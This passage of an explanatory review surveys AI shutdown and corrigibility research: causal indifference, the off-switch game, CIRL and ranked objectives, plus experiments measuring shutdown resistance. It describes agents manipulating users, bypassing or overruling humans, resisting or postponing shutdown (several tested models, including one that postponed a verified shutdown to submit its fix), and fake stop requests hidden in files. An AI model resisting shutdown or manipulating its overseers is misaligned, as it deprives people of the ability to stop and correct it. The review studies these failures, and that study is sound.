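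The proof for causal indifference shows how. Suppose the expected normal reward always lies between −η and η, and each disobedient policy fails to stop with probability at least p under do(H=0). Disobedience can then gain at most 2η on the normal task and costs at least kp, so any k above 2η/p rules it out. With η = 10 and p = 0.01, the penalty has to exceed 2,000. (A smallest p exists because there are finitely many policies.)

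The proofs therefore derive obedience from the size of the penalty but assume vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and call the first condition a "bridging assumption". The flattering chatbot meets all the other conditions in both lists, so it shows what happens when that assumption fails.

The assumption is also strict because it covers *every* optimal policy. In the original chatbot example, manipulation reverses the user's request and the normal reward is conversation time. Under do(H=1) the chat continues whether or not the chatbot manipulates anyone, and under do(H=0) an obedient chatbot stops either way. Manipulation and honesty therefore score the same, and a causally indifferent chatbot might do either, so the assumption fails even though the chatbot gains nothing by manipulating. Even a slight effect of manipulation on the reward would break the tie, in favour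 of honesty if it lowered the reward and in favour of manipulation if it raised it.

The assumption that such an agent avoids manipulating people is most plausible when its task has little to do with the human's judgement. Someone who watches a box-sorting robot through their own camera can see whether it is damaging the boxes, and nothing the robot does to sort faster is likely to obscure their view. The assumption is least plausible for chatbots and recommenders, whose whole task is to affect what people think and do. Farquhar and colleagues make much the same assumption when they require a delicate variable to be stable.

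Agents that report on their own work are an intermediate case. Suppose the shop owner has a rule that the agent may not work on any day it hasn't written a report. Writing a report takes effort and brings an indifferent agent no reward, so it writes no reports, true or false. The owner therefore stops it every day, which satisfies the assumption that the owner is vigilant, but the agent never does any bookkeeping. To get useful work out of it, the designer would have to reward it for writing reports, and that reward might encourage reports that are merely reassuring rather than accurate.

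### What shutdown instructability still allows

Requiring vigilance directly would rule out the flattering chatbot but not all manipulation, because vigilance concerns only the request to stop. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power.

Suppose the cure is worth 100 units to the human, and the agent's use of the extra computing power will do them 30 units of harm. Letting the agent continue is worth 70 and stopping it is worth 0, so a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. They would have been better off with the cure alone, but the definition compares continuing only with stopping. The agent could do up to 100 units of harm before a vigilant human had a reason to stop it.

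If the agent has already handed over the cure when the human decides whether to stop it, the human keeps the 100 after a stop and loses 30 by letting the agent continue. A vigilant human would then stop it, so an agent that wants computing power does best to hand over the cure last.

Carey and Everitt also accept that an agent might manipulate someone *into* being vigilant, as long as it does enough good to make up for the harm. The agent might also change what is good for the human. In the chatbot model nothing affects the user's values, but the general definition doesn't forbid it. A chatbot could make people fond of chatting, and if U follows their new values, continuing is good for them. They still count as vigilant under the formula, because there is nothing they need to stop.

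Their main reason for accepting all this is that, when it comes to shutdown, the worry is that a powerful agent will manipulate people to avoid being shut down. That priority is reasonable, and the case for it is stronger than it first appears, provided the developer applies the definition at every moment of a long interaction. An agent that used its new computing power to escape a later request would then be disobedient at that later moment, so the definition excludes manipulation that ends with the human unable to stop the agent. It still allows manipulation that leaves the human poorer or the agent more powerful, so a developer shouldn't advertise an agent that meets the definition as non-manipulative.

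Their other reason is that a behavioural definition is easy to test. The behavioural test of intention weakens this argument somewhat, since it doesn't require access to an agent's internals either. One could guarantee the agent its computing power and see whether it drops the manipulative talk. If it does, it intended to influence the human's decision, and a rule against such intentions would exclude the cancer case.

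But that rule would also forbid the agent from openly asking for computing power and giving its reasons, because that too is an attempt to influence a decision. A usable rule would have to distinguish between means of influence. One candidate requires that the human would still agree if they understood what the agent was doing and why. This would exclude an agent that hides the loss of 30, but not one that says it will release the cure only in exchange for the computing power, since a fully informed human would accept that bargain and be 70 better off than with no deal.

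## What must the agent believe about the person who can stop it?

Vigilance depends on how the real person behaves, but an agent trying to ensure vigilance has only its own model of that person. The honest bookkeeping agent's owner reads the daily report nine days out of ten. Suppose the agent believes the owner reads it every day. The agent would then calculate that an accurate report is enough for it to meet all three conditions of shutdown instructability, but it would in fact fail the vigilance condition.

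Carey and Everitt state their definitions in the true model, so an agent with a false picture of the human can fail the conditions while trying to meet them. This matters more for an agent that stops because it thinks the human knows best, since it needs a correct model of the human. An agent that stops on command mostly needs a correct model of wires, processes and subagents.

### Evidence or intervention

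Suppose an agent's work is harmful with probability 0.1. The person in charge asks it to stop with probability 0.9 if the work is harmful, and with probability 0.1 if it isn't. A request arrives. An agent that treats the request as evidence conditions on it:

P(harm | request) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

An agent that treats the request as an intervention, do(H=0), cuts the link between the harm and the request, so its estimate of the probability of harm stays at 0.1.

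In a simple example, continuing is worth 1 to the person if the work is harmless and −5 if it is harmful, and stopping is worth 0. Before any request, the agent puts the probability of harm at 0.1, so continuing is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An agent that conditions on the request raises that probability to 0.5. Continuing is then worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the agent stops because it now believes stopping is better for the person. An agent that intervenes on the request still values continuing at 0.4, and would continue if it cared only about the person's welfare. It stops because its designers gave it a separate reason to, such as the shutdown reward in causal indifference.

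The advantage of intervening is that the agent obeys without having to be persuaded. If the person's loss from harmful work is only 0.5, the agent that conditions calculates that continuing is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 even after a request, so it ignores the request. With the original loss of 5, it also ignores the request if it starts out more confident that the work is harmless. A prior probability of harm of 0.01 rises only to about 0.08 after the request, so continuing is still worth about 0.5. The agent that intervenes stops in both cases, provided the penalty for not stopping is large enough.

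The drawback is that the agent that intervenes learns nothing from the request. Suppose that before stopping, the agent can do a clean-up that loses 2 but prevents a further loss of 10 if the work was harmful. If the probability of harm is 0.5, the clean-up prevents an average loss of 5, which is more than 2, so it is worth doing. At 0.1 it prevents an average loss of only 1, so the agent that intervenes skips it unless it can see the harm for itself.

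This agent also ignores signs that a request is coming. An objection in the replies to Taylor's post imagines an AI that sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, people press a button if and only if the coin landed heads. With invented values, a paperclip is worth 3 if people press the button, a staple is worth 2 if they don't, and anything else is worth 0. The AI ought to follow the coin, but an AI that intervenes on the button scores its policies as if the button had nothing to do with the coin:

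| Policy | Score under intervention | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Always make paperclips | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make staples | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The AI therefore always makes paperclips. This is arguably what the designers asked for, since the coin matters only through the button and the AI is supposed to disregard what causes a press. The objection is that we want more from the AI. If it saw people reaching for the button, it could conclude that its goal was probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown early, without trying to influence them. Whether any design can do this robustly was left open.

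### The off-switch game

Another family of designs depends on the agent learning from the request. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure of the value, U_a, that the human would place on a certain action. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

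With the same numbers as before, U_a is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, so acting at once is worth 0.4. A rational human who knows U_a stops the robot exactly when the action is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.9. The difference of 0.5 is the expected harm that the human prevents. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

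- E[U_a | U_a > 0] × P(U_a > 0), which the robot would lose by switching itself off, and
- E[−U_a | U_a < 0] × P(U_a < 0), which it would lose by acting at once.

Neither quantity can be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling the switch. If it thinks the action could be good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

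The result depends on why the human presses the switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 18% chance that the human will press it, whether or not the action is harmful. Waiting is then worth 0.82 × 0.4, or about 0.33, which is less than the 0.4 the robot expects from acting at once.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the human makes mistakes. With the error-prone person from the earlier example, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.76, compared with 0.4 for acting immediately. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 1 expects only 0.9 from waiting for this person, and 1 from acting. A robot that is certain what the human wants defers only if the human never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot keeps its off-switch only if it is uncertain. Sometimes the robot's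 confidence is appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off-switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the decision as a comparison between the agent's confidence that it will choose correctly and its confidence that the human will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for this when the robot's belief about U_a is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

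advantage of waiting = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

P(C) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. π is the chance that the human allows the action, and π′ is how fast that chance rises as the action becomes more valuable. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision depends on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if presses were random.

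A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes worse choices, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore should not make the robot as uncertain as possible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the robot can learn about U_a only from the human. Suppose it could instead disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is harmful, and then decide. In the example, doing so would be worth 0.9, compared with 0.76 for waiting, so the robot would have a reason to disable the switch even though it is uncertain and the human is usually right.

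### Learning what the human wants

The off-switch game is a small case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which an agent maximises the human's utility while learning what it is from the human's behaviour. Carey and Everitt apply CIRL to the shutdown problem. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected U, where U depends on the human's latent values L. Their Proposition 18 states that this policy is shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever the human would need it to, if four conditions hold:

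1. By the time of its later decision, the agent knows the human's values.
2. That decision settles whether it shuts down.
3. The human doesn't ask for a stop when continuing would be better.
4. The agent knows everything else the human has observed.

Suppose the later decision affects the human only through shutdown and, given the human's information, stopping would be better for them. The agent knows the human's values and what they have seen, so it can recognise this situation, and it is able to stop. If it didn't stop, it could raise expected U by stopping, so an agent that maximises expected U must stop in every such situation. This argument doesn't seem to need the third condition, which Carey and Everitt use because their proof relies on what a vigilant human would have requested.

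The agent stops here because it knows what is good for the human. It needs the request only if it learned this from the request. Carey and Everitt suggest that CIRL can lead from there to shutdown instructability, because they also prove that a shutdown aligned agent has to obey if it is uncertain about the human's values. That theorem is hard to combine with the first result, which requires the agent to know the human's values when it decides. Carey and Everitt do say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

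### When the human is wrong, or the agent is

An agent that learns from people will sometimes have good reason to overrule them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when a human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. For example, the agent that ignored a request because harmful work would make the person only 0.5 worse off leaves them 0.25 better off, on average, than if it had obeyed.

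That benefit depends on the agent's model being right. For example, the loss might again be 5, and the agent might think people ask for a stop in 60% of harmless cases when the true figure is 10%. After a request, it would put the probability of harm at 0.09/0.63, or about 0.14, and the value of continuing also at about 0.14, when the true value is −2. Milli and colleagues study such errors about how rational the human is and what the human cares about. They suggest that robots decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

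Some errors make the human's input useless to the AI. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the AI calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI has the correct uncertainty about θ and can learn about it from the human. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice.

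In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and θ is 1. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to respond, because it calculates that continuing is worth more.

Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the stop. The human tells the AI to take the safe action, and orders it to shut down if it takes the risky path anyway. A working AI now produces 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if a faulty AI can find a route that avoids the button, and designers who try to prevent that face the difficulties with indifference again. But the hard-coded stop still has the important advantage of relying on one small module that the designers can check, whereas deference relies on the AI's whole prior and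 reward function. This matters because people want a shutdown button for the case where everything else has failed, and the prior can fail too.

Milli and colleagues propose a partial check on the model, in which the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and then tests how well it can predict them. Carey replies that a system that handles only some kinds of error will still resist correction of the others.

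### Private information

An agent may also bypass a rational human whose goals it shares and understands. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a person who wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

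| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person can't tell from the question which code it has. Someone with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses. Someone with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average is 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy, which is the best possible for the pair, the AI bypasses the person half the time.

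Garber and colleagues prove that the AI loses nothing by always deferring if its observations reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the human's do. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can surprisingly make the AI defer less often. So can letting the two communicate a limited amount.

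In the example, full communication removes the conflict. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Without that communication, requiring the AI to always ask lowers the average by 0.75. A developer who wants a stoppable system might well accept that loss, but an AI that only maximises the pair's shared utility won't.

### Distorting a report and decoding it

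In the examples so far, the agent has at most ignored or bypassed the human. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a CIRL agent manipulates the human because it thinks it can undo the effects.

A person prefers action 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third, and reports a preference to the agent. Without manipulation, the report is accurate. Manipulation raises the reported number by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0. An agent that knows this can recover the true preference by subtracting one. Carey and Everitt's results follow if action 0 is shutting down, which is worth 0, and each of the other actions is worth 1 when it matches the person's preference and −1 when it doesn't. Manipulation must also bring a small gain of its own, because in their results it does slightly better than honesty.

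An agent that doesn't manipulate and does what the person reports gets (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. An agent that manipulates and decodes correctly gets the same 2/3 plus the small gain, so it prefers to manipulate. Now suppose that manipulation actually raises this person's report by two:

| True preference | Report the agent expects | Actual report | Action after decoding | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
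| 0 (shut down) | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 (shut down) | 0 |

Leaving aside the small gain, the average is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down at once. The honest policy still gets 2/3, because it doesn't depend on how this person responds to manipulation. (Carey and Everitt describe the second person inconsistently. In their text, this person reports accurately even when manipulated, while their caption has manipulation distort the report in a different way. The result is −2/3 in both cases.)

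They write that the agent manipulates whenever it gives its favoured model the greater probability, but that is too strong with these values. If the gain from manipulation is 0.04, the agent has to be more than 97% sure of its model for the gamble to be worth taking. They also hold that the person stays vigilant when the model changes, but here someone who wants a shutdown reports 2 and loses 1. The example still illustrates well what an overconfident agent might do. Its model of the person is wrong, and the person can't correct it because the agent has also corrupted their report.

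### The request as a warning

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that if a request is evidence, a request to prevent a catastrophe should be very strong evidence. He is responding to Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what the agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks.

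A request to stop changes the agent's forecast because the person making it may know about a catastrophe that the agent has missed. Suppose continuing is normally worth 1, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Without a request, continuing is worth about 0.9. A mild request that is nine times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't lowers this to about 0.1, so the agent continues. An urgent request that is a hundred times as likely lowers it to about −8.9, so the agent stops. Thorstad therefore thinks the argument is stronger if people can express how worried they are.

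He adds that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes has a reason to stop even if its forecast doesn't change. He thinks critics who say it is hard to build agents that will stop before a catastrophe still need to make the case that these agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic request.

The argument puts the burden in the right place, but it works only if the agent holds several beliefs. The agent must consider the catastrophe bad by its own standards. A chatbot that maximises conversation time may learn from a request that the user is miserable and still have no reason to stop. The agent must also believe that the person may know something it doesn't, and that the request is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents, reports that doubts about a request's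 authority were among the reasons agents gave for not complying. Because the request has already arrived in Thorstad's version, the argument covers how the agent responds to the request but not what it did beforehand to make one less likely.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two doubts about the off-switch game that also apply here. The agent might not value learning, in which case it has no reason to wait for the human's answer. Or it might value learning but not be certain to learn our actual preferences. Carey's AI with the flipped sign is a simple example of the second problem, because more information about θ doesn't bring it closer to valuing what the human values.

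### The request as interference

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls an agent *settled* if it expects its overseers' interventions neither to teach it anything useful about its goal nor to catch its mistakes. To such an agent, an override is only a risk. Suppose its goal is worth 10 if nobody intervenes, and there is a 10% chance of an override that reduces that value by 8. The expected loss is 0.8, so whatever its goal is, the agent would be better off if people were less inclined to intervene.

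This gives the agent a reason to act only if it can reduce the risk in a way that gains it more than it loses. It might try to influence its overseers or make itself indispensable to them. Clark doesn't claim to know which method would work best, or whether any would be worthwhile.

An agent can be certain of its goal without being settled. If it expects its overseers to catch mistakes that would otherwise lose it 1 unit of value on average, oversight is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to it, so it has a reason to keep them able to intervene. Clark accepts that an agent also prefers to defer if it has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly models people as the source of that goal. He conjectures that settled agents are the default, but says that this isn't a result and that other researchers expect the opposite.

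Caring about human welfare may not solve the problem. The people who can stop an agent are a small part of the population whose welfare it might be trying to promote. Clark assumes that the frontier laboratories and their regulators comprise about 20,000 people, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the agent weighs everyone's welfare equally, and manipulation harms only the people manipulated, then even destroying the welfare of all 20,000 would reduce the total by about 2.5 millionths. Clark notes that this calculation fails on theories of welfare that treat autonomy as a constraint, or that count a loss of control over the agent as a harm to everybody.

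Neither a settled agent nor a causally indifferent one learns anything from a request. The causally indifferent agent also plans as if it couldn't influence the request, so it has no reason to interfere. Without that assumption, an agent needs either to learn something from people or to value their control for some other reason.

### What each approach asks of the agent

| Approach | What the agent must believe or know | What can happen if it is wrong |
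|---|---|---|
| Causal indifference | What counts as a request and as a shutdown, but nothing about why the person asks | It misses a request or leaves something running |
| Deference in the off-switch game | That it may be wrong about what the person wants, and that their choice is good evidence | It bypasses or overrules them |
| CIRL under Proposition 18 | The person's values and everything they have observed | It stops, or carries on, at the wrong times |
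| Treating a request as a warning (Thorstad) | That the request is genuine, and that the person may know of a harm the agent cares about | It dismisses the warning |
| A hard-coded stop (Carey) | Nothing about the person once the order arrives | Its errors don't affect its response to the order, but may lead it to avoid the button |
| Shutdown instructability as a constraint | How the person will respond to what it does, and what is good for them | It counts a person as vigilant who isn't |

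## Can these definitions be used to build or test AI systems?

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm called constrained optimisation for building a shutdown instructable agent. It picks the policy with the highest expected reward R among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. The designer may choose any R. If at least one such policy exists, the result is shutdown instructable by definition, so the proof is one line long.

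Unlike the indifference methods, constrained optimisation doesn't have to assume that the agent leaves people vigilant, so it would reject the policy of the chatbot that flatters its users to earn a commission.

### What the algorithm has to know

Vigilance and caution are difficult to apply because both depend on U, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who could write U down could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less use for instructions. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible systems because designers make mistakes about utility, so an algorithm that takes U as an input doesn't meet their aim.

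This concession may go slightly too far, because the constraints depend on only part of U. Vigilance depends only on whether continuing is better or worse than stopping, and a human who asks for too many stops can still be vigilant. Suppose the shop owner's bookkeeping agent does sound work on half the days, worth 1 each, and the designer knows only that a bad day causes a loss of between 2 and 8. Without a report, continuing is worth at most ½ − 1 = −½ on average. The owner is therefore right to stop the agent on every day without a report, whatever the true loss.

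But a wide range of possible losses makes the agent useless. If one reassuring report in a hundred is wrong, and the loss on a bad day might be 200, continuing after such a report could be worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. To be sure of being vigilant, the owner would have to stop the agent every day.

Optimisation causes a further problem when a designer replaces the exact constraints with a learned check. Suppose the check catches 99% of the policies that mislead people, and the agent has 1,000 such policies that get more reward than any honest one. About ten of them pass. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that pass, so it is almost certainly a misleading one.

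### Substitutes for the human's utility

Carey and Everitt list existing methods meant to achieve something close to vigilance or caution without full knowledge of U. For vigilance, they suggest AI advisors that debate the merits of a plan, agents that explain the consequences of their plans, indifference methods that remove a reason to lie, and interpretability tools that examine a model's internal workings for signs of lying.

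Debate looks like the most useful of these methods for the shop, because a second system rewarded for finding mistakes would have a reason to tell the owner about errors the first one hid. This works only if the owner can follow the argument and the two systems don't miss the same errors. The usefulness of explained plans depends on how the designer rewards the explanations, since an agent rewarded for satisfying the owner may learn to reassure. Neither method helps on the one day in ten when the owner reads nothing.

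A method that detects lies would miss a report that is true but omits the errors. Indifference still leaves other motives for lying, such as the flattering chatbot's commission.

For caution, Carey and Everitt suggest penalties for large or irreversible effects. One of these, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve various other goals. This might not penalise the agent that moves the books into a format only it can read, because while that agent runs, it can convert the books back and still do everything it could do before. Once it is stopped, nobody can convert them back. A penalty suited to caution would have to measure what the *owner* could still achieve without the agent.

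Obedience doesn't depend on U, but it does need a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt write that the agent would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. They expect some existing methods to fall short of the definition because it requires vigilance with probability one.

### Ranked objectives

Aran Nayebi takes a different route in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starting from a negative result about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. The result concerns worlds with three features:

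- an "off" action, after which the reward is zero for ever
- an action that overwrites all later rewards with a constant, more than twice the highest ordinary reward
- catastrophic states in which the agent's reward is nevertheless positive.

Nayebi proves that no single reward meets all the formal requirements of Soares and colleagues across such worlds. For example, if the highest ordinary reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, ordinary work yields a total discounted reward of at most 10 and switching off yields 0, but overwriting the reward with 3 yields 30.

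That argument applies only to agents that count reward from an overwritten reward function as a gain. Holtman's terminal agent scores future steps with its present reward function, so it would gain nothing by overwriting that function.

Nayebi's alternative is an agent with five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
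2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty between 0 and 1, based on attainable utility preservation.
5. Usefulness: the ordinary task reward, which has a fixed upper and lower limit.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for failing to ask. Suppose the weights are 400, 300, 200, 100 and 1, and the task reward is between −10 and 10. If an agent that would have acted without approval waits instead, its deference score rises by 2, which adds 800 to the sum. At worst, waiting also lowers the sum by 400 for truthfulness, 100 for impact and 20 for usefulness. The agent still gains at least 280, so the best policy always asks. Similar comparisons show that it tells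 no lies and takes the option with the least impact.

This holds for a single round, even if the human makes mistakes or the agent has private information that would otherwise give it a reason to act without asking. Nayebi's agent can also send messages, so it can share that information when it asks.

But a weighted sum is still a single reward. The agent asks first because, as in the corrigibility transformation, the designer rewards the choice itself and not only its consequences. The proofs assume that rewards stay within fixed limits. Over many steps, this agent would also have an incentive to replace all five scores with a large enough constant.

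### What the guarantees cover

An agent that always asks can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 to the human and stopping is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so the agent defers properly and the human still gets −2. To show that the agent benefits people, Nayebi assumes that they are vigilant and that stopping is harmless, then applies Carey and Everitt's result. The design is meant to avoid needing the human's utility function, but the proof that it benefits people still depends on that function through these two assumptions. Truthfulness makes vigilance more likely but doesn't guarantee it because, as Nayebi acknowledges, a truthful message can omit crucial information.

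A real agent would have to learn the five scores, and Nayebi proves that small errors lead to a small chance of failure. The theorem assumes a limit on the *largest* error in any situation, although the abstract describes the errors as mean-squared. Limiting the largest error is a much stronger assumption, because a model can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare case. If planning is perfect and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is ½, the weights above give a bound on the chance of failure of about 162 times the largest error in any score. To keep this bound below 1%, every score would have to be accurate to within 0.00006 in every situation.

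The extension to many rounds looks weaker still. It requires the safety margins to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Nayebi says this is possible for discount factors up to 1/3, but the real limit seems to be about 0.1, where a reward one step away counts a tenth as much as a reward now. (The margin for low impact is at most the fourth weight, while the required order makes the four safety weights total more than 4.5 times that weight. Nayebi appears to raise one weight at a time.) For agents with higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

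The bound on human benefit over many rounds applies in even fewer cases. It is informative only if the expected task reward equals the maximum possible reward in every situation where the agent behaves safely, and the formula then allows no error.

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. No program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate these requirements, because such a program could solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Nayebi says that a fast randomised check is possible over a limited number of steps. This seems too strong as stated. An agent could draw a random string and misbehave only if the string solves a hard logic puzzle. To tell whether the agent's chance of misbehaving is zero or just tiny, the check would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Repeated runs can show that violations are rare but cannot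 rule them out.

### Sending a stop request

A tester can carry out do(H=0) by typing "stop" into a running task, regardless of what the agent has done so far. The share of runs in which everything then shuts down is an estimate of obedience.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes a well-known experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and a script that fetched each new one. Partway through, a notice warned the models that the next call would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it answered later questions anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

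These figures don't quite measure disobedience, because this version didn't include an instruction to allow the shutdown. The versions with that instruction are closer to do(H=0). Telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that the shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task. Telling it that this instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2%.

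*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, reports that, perhaps surprisingly, the models Schlatter and colleagues tested resisted more when the shutdown instruction moved from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind traced such resistance to unclear instructions, both in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in other models. By Thorstad's account, they eliminated it in three models by also telling them to comply by continuing to call the script. The models still did not resist when they learned that the shutdown would wipe and replace them. Thorstad adds that the original test used a single task that involved no serious harm, and that most of the remaining problem came from one model.

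This is good evidence against an innate wish to survive. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is harmless, since an agent that resists shutdown to finish its task has the motive that Soares and colleagues described. People who need to stop a system quickly may also not find the best wording. Still, an experimenter measuring obedience has to make sure the model can recognise a request and has the information it needs to carry it out, or the result will not separate disobedience from confusion.

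### Turning ordinary tasks into tests

*ShutdownMod*, a method from Param Biyani and colleagues in October 2026, addresses some of this by testing shutdown within existing tasks. They take the record of an agent at work, cut it off at a random point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator.

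They tested seven models with six different requests, each made at ten points in 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents).

The models also received the same requests with no way to check the source, and fake requests hidden in files and query results, which they should have ignored. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

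| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

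Fable 5 complied with genuine requests when it could check them and ignored nearly all the fake ones, but when it couldn't check, it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked. This wouldn't violate obedience alone, since the definition never penalises an unnecessary stop. In the causal model, H stands for the principal's request, and the designer must ensure that the agent can recognise it.

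Doubts about the source don't explain every failure, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in SWE-chat came after the signature check had confirmed the request. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. When warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, the same model decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

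Both models' rates changed with timing, which a test at one fixed moment would have missed. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% near the start of the recordings to 2.9% near the end, mostly because it treated fewer requests as suspicious. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

The method doesn't record everything the definition requires. The two benchmarks don't execute the commands a model proposes, so they record the later decision D2 but not the shutdown S. Biyani and colleagues point out that a reply of "terminate" doesn't establish that a process has ended permanently. In SWE-chat, the model under test also didn't produce the earlier part of the session, so the early decision D1 isn't its own. The replay therefore won't reveal whether the model tends to start helpers that nobody can stop.

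### Noticing, deciding and stopping

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) distinguishes noticing a request from obeying it. Agents checked the health of a server, and a "halt" notice arrived after their first or second command. The notice was part of the command's output in half the runs and a message in the conversation in the other half. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never mentioned the notice in the 20 runs where it was in the output, but acknowledged it in all 20 runs where it was a message. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs, and they issued two or three more commands on average.

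With the same set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. Munirathinam also tested a remedy in which the program that runs the agent checks for the notice and ends the run itself. This worked in all 120 attempts with six models, compared with 23% when stopping was left to the models.

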